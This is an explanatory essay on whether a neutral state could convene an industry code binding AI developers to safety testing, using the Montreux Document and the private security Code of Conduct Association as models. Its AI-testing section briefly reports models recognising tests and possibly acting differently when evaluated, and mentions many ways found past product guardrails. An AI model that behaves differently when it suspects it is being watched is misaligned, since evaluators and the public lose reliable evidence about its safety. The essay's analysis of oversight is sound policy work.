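# Could a neutral state bind AI developers to safety testing through an industry code? The Montreux Document and the private security Code of Conduct Association as models

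## Background on non-binding codes and AI safety testing

An industry code of conduct is a written set of rules that companies agree to follow although no law obliges them to. Private security companies, which sell guarding, protection and related services, have had the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (the Code) since 2010. The Code grew out of the Montreux Document, a non-binding text on private military and security companies that a group of states agreed in 2008. The Code addresses the companies themselves, and the International Code of Conduct Association (the Association), a body in Geneva, has overseen their compliance since 2013.

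Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, have been making similar, legally non-binding promises to governments that they will test their models for danger. The Stimson Center case study *Private Actors, State Responsibility* (2024) recommends the private security arrangement as a model for cyberspace. The equivalent for AI would be a safety testing norm, meaning a shared expectation that a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, admits outside evaluators and acts on the results.

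### Soft law and why anyone chooses it

Lawyers call agreed rules of this sort soft law. No court enforces them directly, though laws, contracts or licences can adopt them. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) defines the term for states, and includes both nonbinding texts that interpret binding rules and promises that "create expectations about future conduct". The Montreux Document mainly interprets, since it restates law that already bound the states, while company codes and the AI commitments consist mainly of promises.

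The line between non-binding commitments and ordinary politics is blurry. The United States never ratified SALT II, its 1979 arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration denied any legal duty to follow it. Reagan then announced that the country would comply as long as the Soviets did, and both sides complied for several years.

Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations for why parties negotiate a text and then declare it non-binding. One is that the parties sometimes need only a common rule, much as drivers need to agree on a side of the road, and nobody gains by deviating. A non-binding text is then enough, and it may be easier to produce than a binding one.

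Their second explanation concerns the losses that breaches cause. A treaty deters more violations than a declaration because breaking it harms the violator more. But the violator's lost reputation does not benefit the other party, and retaliation hurts both, so each breach of a hard rule leaves the parties jointly worse off. When the extra expected loss from breaches exceeds the benefit of the extra deterrence, the softer form is better for the parties.

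The third explanation fits AI testing best. Parties who doubt that today's rule will suit them next year may want departures from it to be cheap, because an influential party can then shift the rule without a formal renegotiation. The price is that cheap departures also help a party that simply wants to cheat. (The last explanation, about the influence of international tribunals' rulings on states outside the case, has little bearing on industry codes.)

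Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, treat softness as a matter of degree that depends on how strict the obligation is, how precise the wording is, and how much power a third party has. Guzman and Meyer prefer to define soft law by its legal status alone. The older scheme is still useful for analyzing a code, because a voluntary text can be precise and provide for an inspector, while a binding one can be so vague that almost any conduct complies.

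Binding law on private force has a discouraging history. States began negotiating a United Nations convention against mercenaries in the late 1970s and adopted it in 1989, but it did not enter into force until 2001. By the Stimson Center's count, 37 states had ratified it, with little or no enforcement.

Companies have their own reasons to adopt voluntary measures. Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that such measures let firms try different ways of meeting a goal and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. The paper also lists drawbacks: a company can sign and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways outsiders cannot confirm. Its signature may still give the public the impression that something has changed.

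### How a voluntary text gains force

A code can start out voluntary and later carry serious consequences for companies that ignore it. This can happen in at least five ways, and private security has examples of most of them.

- **Statute.** A legislature or government writes the code into law. Swiss rules require Association membership for certain security services that companies provide abroad in "complex environments".
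- **Licence.** A regulator makes adherence a condition of permission to operate. In the United States, state medical boards license home-trained doctors only if a private accrediting body has approved their medical school.
- **Purchasing condition.** A public buyer refuses to deal with firms outside the scheme. The United Nations and several governments, among them the United States and the United Kingdom, require Association membership in good standing for particular security contracts.
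- **Private contract.** A commercial client puts the code into its terms, as some clients of security companies have done. A breach of the code is then a breach of contract, which a court can enforce.
- **Expulsion.** An association removes a member. A security company that lost its membership would also lose access to every buyer that insists on good standing.

The Stimson Center describes the result as a "mosaic" of laws and contracts that repeat the same standards. A statute covers everyone in a jurisdiction, while a purchasing condition covers only firms that want to sell to the buyer. Expulsion has almost no force unless a law, licence or customer requires membership, because the expelled company can otherwise carry on operating.

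### What a convenor does

A convenor is the state or body that calls the parties together, hosts the talks and manages the drafting. The convenor decides whose objections count by choosing whom to invite, and it controls the draft, so it also decides which compromise the others react to.

The convenor also needs a decision rule that the parties will accept. Twelve representatives, four each from governments, companies and civil society, aimed for consensus on the Association's governance framework. If consensus failed, a proposal needed eight votes, including at least two from each group, so three members of any one group could block it. According to the Stimson Center, the possibility of a vote pushed the participants towards agreement.

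Parties might prefer a neutral convenor because other states have a stake in the wording. Critics will suspect a state that hires many security companies of protecting its suppliers, and the companies will stay away if the draft comes from a state that wants the industry banned. A state with less to gain from any particular clause can circulate the same text and have people debate its content rather than the state's motives. Companies and campaigners can also attend without seeming to take a government's side. Switzerland was the neutral convenor for private security, and the industry asked it to develop a mechanism for companies after the Montreux Document had dealt only with states.

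Neutrality reduces a state's leverage. A country that buys little from an industry and hosts few of its firms can invite companies to sign a code but can't force them to.

### Safety testing of a frontier model in 2026

Developers run two broad types of test on a model before release. Capability tests measure what the model could do if someone tried to misuse it or if it acted against its developer's wishes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the main subjects: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, deception, AI research, and autonomous action. Testers have to draw out the model's best performance, because a half-hearted attempt produces a low score that makes the model look safer than it is. The same document warns that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

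Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do. A tester may give it a long task with tools and watch whether it deceives, obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or helps with a request it should refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports one such test, run without the extra safeguards the company applies in production. The model refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

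Models increasingly recognize tests, which weakens this second family. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to judge whether awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. It found this in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Readers can't tell how far to discount the results if they don't know whether the model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test.

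Test results improve safety only if developers act on them. Most developers' policies rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, under which a developer takes a stated step, such as adding safeguards, if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve developers with published policies.

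Anthropic, for example, uses two biological thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are versions of the same model, places that model between the two thresholds, a judgment the company holds "with some uncertainty". Fable, the version for general use, has extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos, the version for vetted users, has looser ones.

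Each company writes its own thresholds, so the same capability can trigger a response at one developer and none at another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two releases from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" and introduced deployment safeguards and a restricted-access program. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to trigger. Anthropic limited the model to selected organizations anyway (Epoch AI, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", June 2026).

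Outside evaluators, including METR, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and specialist groups, provide a second opinion. Their conclusions are limited by the access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, "black-box" access, the evaluator sends the model prompts and reads the answers, with minimal information about how the developer built it. At the highest, "white-box" access, the evaluator can study the model's internals and has comprehensive documentation. The middle level falls between these in both model access and information. The paper treats time for testing as a separate matter, and outside evaluators often get little of it.

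The last element is publication. A system card accompanies a model's release and summarizes the tests, the threshold judgments and the safeguards. Some developers also publish risk reports, which argue at greater length that the danger from their models is low.

### What an outsider can verify

Anyone can check that a policy exists, that it named a threshold before the release, and that a system card appeared. Anyone with an account can also test the public model and attack its safeguards. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI products.

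The public cannot check much of the rest. It cannot test a model without its safeguards, so a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. It also cannot examine models that companies use only internally, or see how managers responded to an unwelcome test result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers keep discretion at key decision points and that their commitments have sometimes weakened without clear justification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that the first step is for outside investigators to produce and publish far more evidence.

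An evaluator with access to a company's internal information can catch errors that outside readers cannot. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was weak evidence anyway. METR still accepted the conclusion based on other evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

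Independent evaluation of AI systems has expanded quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that as of December 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. By October 2026, a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

The public sees only part of what such a team learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. Terms vary between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under a contract that let Anthropic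 veto publication altogether, though Anthropic redacted nothing. Outsiders can therefore often verify that a competent evaluator examined the evidence and what it concluded, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

### Five questions for any code

Private security and AI differ in so many ways that a general comparison soon turns vague. Five questions keep it specific.

The share of the industry that has signed a code matters more than the number of signatories, as does whether governments and civil society have a vote alongside the companies.

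Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show completion. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is looser, committing developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" without specifying who decides what is appropriate (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

An auditor's income and access matter as much as its skill. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

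A finding that a company has breached the code may lead to a private letter, a public report, a lost contract or a prosecution. If a breach has no consequences, a company can treat the code as publicity.

Firms that never sign can undercut those that pay to comply, and the most dangerous firms may have the strongest reasons not to sign. An accident at one of these firms can also harm those that did sign. Brundage and colleagues note that the accident at Three Mile Island set back the whole nuclear industry, including its safer companies.

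## The Montreux Document of 2008

In December 2005 the Swiss government adopted a report on private military and security companies and told its Federal Department of Foreign Affairs to start an international initiative on their conduct in conflict zones. The department thought that states supervised these companies unevenly and that companies and employees who committed crimes often escaped the consequences. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organization that promotes the laws of war, joined Switzerland in convening the initiative. Governments first met in January 2006.

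The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had made the subject urgent. Saner (2015), in *Private Military and Security Companies*, quotes Amnesty International as saying that contractors there outnumbered US military personnel and that some took part in interrogations. US Army investigators implicated several civilian contractors in the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison near Baghdad, which became public in 2004.

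The most notorious incident happened on 16 September 2007, when the talks were already under way. Guards from the American company Blackwater, working for the US State Department, opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad and killed 17 civilians by the Iraqi government's count. An order left over from the US-led occupation shielded foreign contractors from Iraqi courts. A US jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

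Governments had already met twice before the Nisour Square shootings, so the shootings cannot have prompted the initiative, but they gave the three remaining meetings a concrete case. Although the finished text names no incident, good practice 22 addresses the immunity problem that the shootings exposed. Under it, a state that negotiates the legal status of its contractors abroad should settle who has jurisdiction over them, so that victims have a remedy.

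### Who negotiated

Experts from 17 governments drafted the text. Iraq and Afghanistan, where many of the companies worked, took part, as did China, South Africa, Angola and Sierra Leone. The others were the United States, Canada, Australia and eight European countries: Switzerland, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Austria, Sweden, Poland and Ukraine. The convenors wanted states that the industry affected most or that had experience dealing with it.

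Saner later listed the 50 largest known companies, and 45 of them were legally registered in one of these 17 states, including 27 in the United States and 12 in the United Kingdom. Saner warns that information about companies in developing countries is scarce, so the list probably misses some of them.

Industry representatives, academics and NGOs contributed through four expert meetings, but only governments could approve the text. They did so by consensus on 17 September 2008, at the end of a three-day meeting in Montreux. Two trade associations, one international and one British, soon declared their support, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Swiss Initiative comes alive*.

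The talks took 32 months, while the UN mercenary convention had taken more than two decades. The ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009), a booklet containing the text and explanatory comments, says the convenors ruled out a treaty because it would have taken many years and because governments held strong and opposing views of the industry.

The Montreux Document saved much of that time by restating law that already bound the participants. No government had to accept a new duty, so China and the United States could endorse the same text. A convenor for AI testing could not save time this way, because there is almost no international law on testing models to restate.

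### Part One: what the law already required

The Montreux Document defines private military and security companies by the services they provide, "irrespective of how they describe themselves", so a firm cannot escape the definition by calling itself a consultancy. These services include armed guarding, operating weapons systems, holding prisoners and training local forces.

The Montreux Document sorts states by their relationship to a private security company. The contracting state hires the company, the territorial state is where it operates, and the home state is where it is registered. If its main management is in a different country, that country is the home state instead, which makes it harder to avoid scrutiny by registering somewhere lenient. One government can hold two roles, as the United States did when it was both the contracting state and the home state for Blackwater in Iraq.

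Part One consists of 27 statements of existing law. The first begins, "Contracting States retain their obligations under international law, even if they contract PMSCs" (private military and security companies). For example, an occupying power that hires guards must still keep public order in the territory it occupies. A state cannot outsource certain tasks at all. The Geneva Conventions require a responsible officer to run a prisoner-of-war camp, so a state may outsource the camp's catering or paperwork but not its command.

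Contracting, territorial and home states must all ensure, within their power, that companies respect the laws of war. A contracting state must make sure that the guards it hires know these laws and are trained in them. It must also take steps to prevent violations and use regulations, discipline or the courts to suppress any that occur. All three types of state must have laws to punish grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, such as the willful killing of civilians, and must search for the suspects.

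Whether a state did enough to prevent a crime is a separate question from whether the crime counts as the state's own act. Statement 7 covers the second question. A contract alone does not make a government responsible for what its contractor does. The government becomes responsible if:

- it has incorporated the company into its armed forces;
- the company belongs to an armed group under the state's command;
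- the company is exercising governmental authority that the state has formally given it; or
- the company is acting on the state's instructions or under its effective control.

The ICRC calls these cases the exception. It thinks a company running a prison would probably meet the third condition. The state owes reparations for any violation that counts as its own.

The laws of war bind the parties to a conflict and individual people, and human rights law binds states, so a private security company as such has duties only where national law imposes them. Its guards can be prosecuted for war crimes whatever the terms of their contract, and its managers can be prosecuted if they had effective control over the guards and failed to exercise it properly. But the company itself may not have broken any international rule, even though it recruited, trained and deployed the guards.

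### Part Two: the 73 good practices

Part Two offers officials 23 good practices for contracting states, 29 for territorial states and 21 for home states, and many of them give the same advice to a different group. The first practice in each group is to decide which services companies may provide, with particular attention to work that could draw guards into combat.

A contracting state then vets the bidders. Officials look at a company's past work, ownership, criminal record, finances, training and complaints procedure. Good practice 5 adds that states should consider ensuring that "lowest price not be the only criterion". To follow this, a procurement office has to score bidders on conduct and training, and sometimes pay more. The winning company's contract should contain the same standards, extend them to subcontractors and let the government end it for a breach. The state should also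 keep staff on site with the authority to oversee the work, and be able to remove individual guards.

Licensing is the main tool of territorial states. Good practice 41 is to require a company to "post a bond that would be forfeited in case of misconduct". To do this, a state needs an agency that can hold the money, investigate allegations and give the company a fair chance to answer them. Other provisions for territorial states include registering weapons by serial number and capping the number of personnel a company may bring in.

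The wording is weaker for home states than for territorial states. Territorial states are "to require" a license, while home states are only "to consider establishing" a system for authorizing services abroad. This puts the heavier burden on the government that may be least able to meet it. The ICRC points out that a state at war may not control all of its territory, whereas a home state can usually act against a company's directors and bank accounts.

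The introduction to Part Two of the Montreux Document states that "no State has the legal obligation to implement any particular good practice". It adds that some practices will not suit every situation and that some states will not have the capacity to implement every one.

### Joining, and who has not joined

A government joins by sending a letter or diplomatic note to the Swiss foreign ministry. *The Montreux Document*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance (DCAF), a foundation that advises states on overseeing their security forces, includes a template of two sentences plus the usual courtesies. The government only has to express support. It does not have to change a law, set a deadline or promise a report.

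Participation grew from the original 17 states to 48 in 2013 and 56 in June 2020. Swiss officials counted 59 for the document's 15th anniversary, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document* now lists 61 states and three international organizations: the European Union, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

Most of the growth has been in Europe. The Council of Europe's *Addressing risks to human rights and the rule of law* (2025) counts 39 of the Council's 46 members among the 61 states. DCAF's list from June 2020 has 25 participants in the United Nations' Western group, 13 in Eastern Europe, 8 in Asia and the Pacific, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 5 in Africa, which has 54 states. Russia, India, Brazil and Nigeria were not on that list.

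The gap matters because companies do much of their most dangerous work outside Europe. A European client or home state can still regulate a company's work in Africa. But if the client, home and territorial states all decline to take part in the document, there is no participant to remind of its duties.

Participants have met through the Montreux Document Forum since December 2014. Switzerland and the ICRC chair it, and DCAF runs its secretariat. The Forum holds plenary meetings, encourages other governments to join, and has set up a network in which national regulators can compare problems. DCAF also advises individual states on their laws. At the third plenary, in April 2017, participants discussed a new tool for writing human rights standards into security contracts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Third Plenary Meeting of Montreux Document Forum*. The Forum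 does not carry out inspections, and the Swiss foreign ministry describes it as a platform for informal exchange.

### Whether states changed their laws

The most detailed review of the document's implementation is Buckland and Burdzy's *Progress and Opportunities, Five Years On*, which dates from its fifth anniversary. The review combined desk research on national rules with discussions at four regional workshops and a questionnaire that Switzerland sent to every participant. Buckland and Burdzy worked for DCAF, and the Swiss foreign ministry funded the project. Twenty of the 48 states answered the questionnaire, but the United States, China, Iraq and South Africa did not.

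Buckland and Burdzy concluded that most participants regulated companies effectively at home. It was often unclear whether their laws also applied to companies working abroad, the problem that had led to Montreux. Licensing agencies were short of money and staff, and some contracts and licenses were awarded more on price than on past conduct. Minimum training standards were often missing or unenforced, monitoring was unsystematic, and victims faced gaps in the law as well as long and expensive court cases.

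The review's examples show that a state can appear to follow a good practice while leaving much undecided. American policy bars contractors from "inherently governmental" functions, which seems to be the kind of decision about permitted services that the drafters wanted. Yet official guidance defined these functions loosely, as those intimately related to the public interest, and still allowed contractors to guard convoys and run prisons. Angola and Iraq had similar problems. For example, an Iraqi rule barred companies from law enforcement without defining it.

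The review describes national rules as they stood in 2013, so it can't show how many resulted from Montreux. Some were clearly older, such as the Iraqi rule, which the occupation authority issued before it dissolved in 2004.

*The Montreux Document is more relevant today*, a Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs interview with two officials for the document's 15th anniversary, gives a higher number. The officials said that 46 participants had a specific law on these companies, which would be more than three quarters of the 59 states participating at the time, but they did not say how many had such a law before joining. Switzerland is the clearest case of the document's influence, since its 2015 statute draws extensively on the good practices. Even there, the officials gave part of the credit to a public debate over a British security company that had opened an office in the country.

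Other reviews found problems similar to those of 2013. A civil society report for the fifth anniversary described significant and continuing challenges, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shadow Report Launch*. An OSCE study of what its participating states report about private military and security companies lists problems including inadequate oversight and national laws that do not apply abroad. It also found that states had little incentive to report, and that the quality of their answers suggested they knew little about the subject.

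### The 72% figure

Supporters of the document often cite Penel and Petersohn's statistical study, *Commercial Military Actors and Civilian Victimization in Africa, Middle East, Latin America*, which combined records of contracts for armed services with data on the deliberate killing of civilians in countries outside Europe between 1980 and 2011. The relevant model used 1,224 observations, each covering one country in one year, and controlled for civil war, regime type, political stability, natural resources and the relative strength of rebels.

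Penel and Petersohn report that the rate of civilian victimization was 72% lower where the clients were governments involved in the Montreux process. The result held when they left out civil wars and when they used the previous year's contracts to predict killings.

DCAF's *Joining the Montreux Document reduces the incidence of violence against civilians* (2022) presents this as strong evidence that implementation works, and the Swiss officials made a similar claim in their interview. But the study recorded only whether a client was one of the original 17 states, not whether it had implemented the document. It treated membership as a sign that a government was satisfied with the international order and had reasons to protect its reputation. It also counted the effect from 2005, three years before the text existed. Governments that already behaved better may have been more likely to join.

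The size of the effect is also less clear than the 72% figure implies. That figure matches the model's estimate of how much the rate fell for these governments' contracts after 2005. But the same model associates their contracts before 2005 with more violence than in places where none of the 17 was a client. Combining the two estimates gives a rate after 2005 about a third lower than in those places.

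The outcome measure is also broad. It covers killings by any government or organized group in the country, whether or not a company took part, but only where the deaths reached 25 in a year. The 17 deaths at Nisour Square would not have reached that threshold on their own. The study is reasonable evidence that these governments hired companies in less violent settings, or with more restraint, after 2005, but it provides very little evidence about whether the good practices caused this change.

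### Criticisms and the convenors' replies

James Cockayne informally advised the convenors from mid-2006 until the text was finished. In *Regulating Private Military and Security Companies*, his account of the negotiation, he considers the document's weaknesses and how it could become a basis for better standards and accountability.

In a later passage that Saner quotes, Cockayne describes military entrepreneurs who recruit in one country, are based in a second and work for a third, perhaps while operating weapons in a fourth to attack targets in a fifth. Montreux's categories do not fully fit such arrangements. The country where a company recruits has only the general duties of "all other States", and although the good practices encourage the remaining governments to cooperate, each can wait for another to act first.

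The most serious weakness is that no one monitors whether participants have adopted any of the good practices, so a government can stay on the list while doing nothing. In 2013, 28 of 48 states did not answer the questionnaire, and the convenors could not compel them to. The ICRC accepts that protection depends on implementation, which it leaves to states and companies. The Forum, which grew out of the five-year review, was a partial response because it gives regulators a reason to keep talking to one another.

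Governments can also choose which practices to adopt. One could, for instance, publish its licensing rules and fee schedule without funding any inspectors. Swiss officials defend this flexibility by saying that legal systems and resources differ. That defense is fair for a poor state emerging from a war, but weaker for a wealthy home state with a large security industry.

Another objection is that rules for hiring these companies make the trade look respectable. The convenors anticipated this in the preface, which says that the text does not endorse their use in any particular circumstance. The ICRC adds that a state remains free to outlaw them. The ICRC's main argument is that the laws of war apply to every armed actor on a battlefield, legitimate or not, so restating those laws does not imply approval of any of them.

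That answer is convincing for Part One but less so for Part Two, because a guide to choosing, licensing and paying contractors does assume that governments will go on using them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Busting the Unaccountability Myth* quotes Paul Seger, who headed the Swiss foreign ministry's international law directorate, as saying that the purpose was to create model rules and not to ban military companies.

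A non-binding text can also be used to argue against a binding one. In talks on a proposed UN framework, the EU's representative said that companies did not operate in a regulatory vacuum and pointed to Montreux's important role, according to the UN Human Rights Council. The convenors had presented the document as a first step, and some supporters still want more. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2025) asked for endorsement of Montreux and for work on a binding convention with licensing, oversight and remedies for victims. In December 2025, ministers agreed that the Council of Europe should endorse the document. They asked a committee to consider whether a new instrument, binding or not, was needed, but only in the 2028–2029 budget cycle.

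Companies cannot join Montreux, because the convenors designed it to remind states of their responsibilities. They encouraged firms to adopt its standards voluntarily and hoped that it would become a basis for self-regulation. Saner is wary of self-regulation. He argues that industry leaders were writing their own guidelines to head off stricter rules, and that these guidelines could leave companies in a gray area with less accountability under the laws of war. The convenors' alternative was the Code of 2010, which set standards for companies drawn from the same bodies of law.

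## The company code and the membership of its Association

Company representatives at the last Montreux meeting, in September 2008, welcomed the document but asked Switzerland to help develop regulation "with teeth" that would apply to companies directly. The document relied on states to put it into effect, and the companies' guards often worked where the state barely functioned. In *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers*, Buzatu gives a detailed account of what followed. She led the drafting for DCAF under a Swiss mandate, and acknowledges that an insider may not be impartial.

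The industry had several reasons to ask for rules. Nisour Square and similar incidents had damaged the reputation of every company, including those with clean records. Companies also wanted one international description of good practice so that they could operate the same way everywhere. At a workshop in March 2009, industry participants suggested that governments write the future code into their purchasing rules, which would exclude competitors that ignored it.

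Fear of a treaty probably mattered less. A United Nations working group had released a draft convention in 2008, but the industry and most Western governments opposed it, so it had little chance of binding the companies' home states.

### Drafting the Code

Switzerland began work in January 2009 and first met each group separately, expecting people to speak more frankly among their peers. The companies wanted a text that distinguished them from mercenaries. They preferred to base it mainly on human rights law, because much of their work took place outside armed conflicts, where the laws of war do not apply. Civil society groups worried that a voluntary code would only approve companies that already behaved well, while the worst firms stayed out. These groups wanted an international body that could receive complaints from victims. Participants who hired guards wanted a public register showing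 which companies complied.

The three groups first met together in June 2009 in Nyon, near Geneva, where industry representatives declared their support for a code with effective oversight. Eight more workshops followed, and the organizers also invited insurers. After the workshops, Swiss officials, DCAF and the Geneva Academy (a center for humanitarian law) revised the text and sent it back to the participants. They also published two drafts for comment.

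The Code's scope changed more than anything else between drafts. The January 2010 version applied everywhere, but the August version covered only "complex environments", meaning places where conflict or disaster had badly weakened the state and the rule of law. The drafters did not want to undermine governments that could regulate companies themselves, and they doubted that an oversight body could afford to monitor companies worldwide. Members of the Association (ICoCA) later removed much of this restriction. Under ICoCA's *Amendments to The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), the Code covers security services generally, wherever they create a risk of abuse or harm to civilians.

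Fifty-eight companies signed the code on 9 November 2010, 22 months after the project began. The participants met this schedule partly by postponing the question of who would check the companies. Buzatu calls the postponement "controversial and risky", but says most participants wanted companies to start changing their operations as soon as possible.

### What the Code requires

The current text, ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), has 70 numbered paragraphs. Like the Montreux Document, it creates no new legal obligations. But companies promise to follow the Code even when a client's contract does not mention it, and to include it in their contracts with staff and subcontractors. They must also refuse any contract that they know would directly and materially conflict with the Code.

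Under the Code, guards must take all reasonable steps to avoid using force and never use more than is strictly necessary. They may fire at people only in self-defense or in defense of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. This firearms rule follows United Nations principles for police almost word for word, but omits the part about making arrests. Private guards are civilians, and the Code gives them no power to fight in a war. If a state formally authorizes them to help enforce the law, police standards apply.

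**Detention.** A company may guard, transport or question detainees only if a state has specifically hired it to do so and its staff know the relevant law. Otherwise, guards may hold someone only in response to an attack, a crime or an imminent threat of violence, and must hand the person over to the authorities as soon as possible.

The Code bans torture, sexual exploitation, human trafficking, forced labor, the worst forms of child labor, and discrimination in hiring. Neither a superior's order nor a state of war excuses torture. A company that knows of torture or reasonably suspects it must tell both the client and a competent public authority.

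**Vetting and training.** Guards must be at least 18. Before arming them, a company must check for relevant criminal convictions, dishonorable discharges and earlier dismissals for conduct that the Code forbids. It must train each guard on the type and model of weapon the guard will carry, repeat the training regularly, and keep employment records for seven years. It must also vet its subcontractors.

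**Incidents and grievances.** A company must investigate and write a report whenever a guard fires a weapon outside training, and after injuries, attacks and several other kinds of incident. The report goes to the client, and to the authorities if the law requires it. The Code does not require the company to send a copy to the Association. The company must also publish a complaints procedure on its website, open to both staff and outsiders. It must investigate complaints promptly and impartially, protect people who complain in good faith from retaliation, and offer effective remedies. It must also have enough insurance or other funds to pay damages.

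An auditor can use documents to check many of these duties, such as those on guards' age and training. It is much harder to establish whether a guard took "all reasonable steps" to avoid shooting someone at a checkpoint, particularly when the company collected the evidence.

### The dispute over oversight

The signatories had promised to help create an independent oversight body within 18 months, but this took almost three years. Until the body opened in September 2013, a company could sign the Code by sending the Swiss government a letter with a short description of its services and a promise to comply. It paid no fee, and nobody checked its conduct. Hundreds more companies signed on these terms. All three groups complained that companies were getting a kind of license for nothing, and critics alleged that some signatories were trainers or consultants who provided no security services.

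The day after the signing conference, companies, governments and civil society groups each elected three people to a temporary steering committee. (Buzatu counts these nine members, while the Stimson Center counts twelve.) Important decisions needed the support of two-thirds of the members present, including at least one from each group, but the committee never took a vote.

The committee's first draft charter, published in January 2012, was 26 pages long. It allowed only companies to join the new body, although they would share its board with governments and civil society. This reflected a common view that the project belonged to the industry. IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights, described it as led by the private sector. After receiving more than 800 comments from nearly 40 organizations, the committee cut the charter to 11 pages and opened membership to governments and civil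 society. A drafting conference in Montreux adopted the result, the Articles of Association, by consensus in February 2013.

The companies gave up the most formal power in this change. They had asked for the initiative and were the only ones promising to follow the Code, yet they accepted a board that could suspend them and in which they held a third of the seats. In return, they avoided a tribunal. The committee had considered binding arbitration for victims' claims but rejected it as expensive, complicated and likely to interfere with local investigations. The Articles rule out imposing a specific award on a company and a complainant.

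Participants also split over whether certification to PSC.1, a management standard for security companies commissioned by the US Department of Defense, should be enough to satisfy the Association. They agreed to let the board choose which standards to recognize and what extra information to require.

Governments gained a vote in exchange for promising to report on their own implementation and encourage compliance through their purchasing. They could declare that their laws prevented them from taking on a particular duty. Some governments wanted influence without joining, so the Articles created an advisory forum for all Montreux participants, though South Africa did not want to take part in the forum either.

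Civil society groups won equal votes but did not get everything else they asked for. Days before the conference, nine organizations, including War on Want and Campaign Against Arms Trade, set conditions for the Code's credibility in their *Civil Society Statement on the Articles of Association* (2013), published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They wanted the text to leave no key issues for later and to include a complaints mechanism that could ensure a remedy. The Articles left the detailed procedures for certification, monitoring and complaints to the future board. Members adopted key procedures only in September 2016, almost six years after the first signatures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Intl. Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers' Association (ICoCA) adopts new procedures*.

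### Votes and seats

ICoCA's *The Articles of Association* divides the membership into companies, governments and civil society organizations. Each member has one vote in the general assembly, which meets at least once a year. An ordinary decision needs a majority of the members present in each group, so the companies cannot carry a decision by outnumbering the others. Amending the Code or the Articles requires two-thirds in each group. Each group elects its own directors.

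The board has twelve directors, four from each group. They serve three-year terms and receive no pay beyond their expenses. Most decisions need eight votes, including at least two from each group.

These rules give each group equal power, so a member of a small group has more power than a member of a large one. If all ten member governments attended, five could defeat an ordinary proposal and four could stop an amendment to the Code. Civil society organizations and companies would need many more votes to do the same. An AI association with these rules would have a small company group. If that group consisted of the twelve developers that METR lists with published safety policies, six of them could block an ordinary decision.

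### Three ways for a company to belong

The 2013 Articles let uncertified companies join provisionally until one year after members approved the certification procedures. The Association later moved this deadline to September 2018. In 2017, members replaced provisional membership with a class of transitional members, which ICoCA's *Transitional Membership Process* (2020) describes. Transitional members pay the same dues as certified members and have equal votes, but must obtain certification within two years. Companies already in the Association had until April 2020, nearly a decade after the first companies signed the Code.

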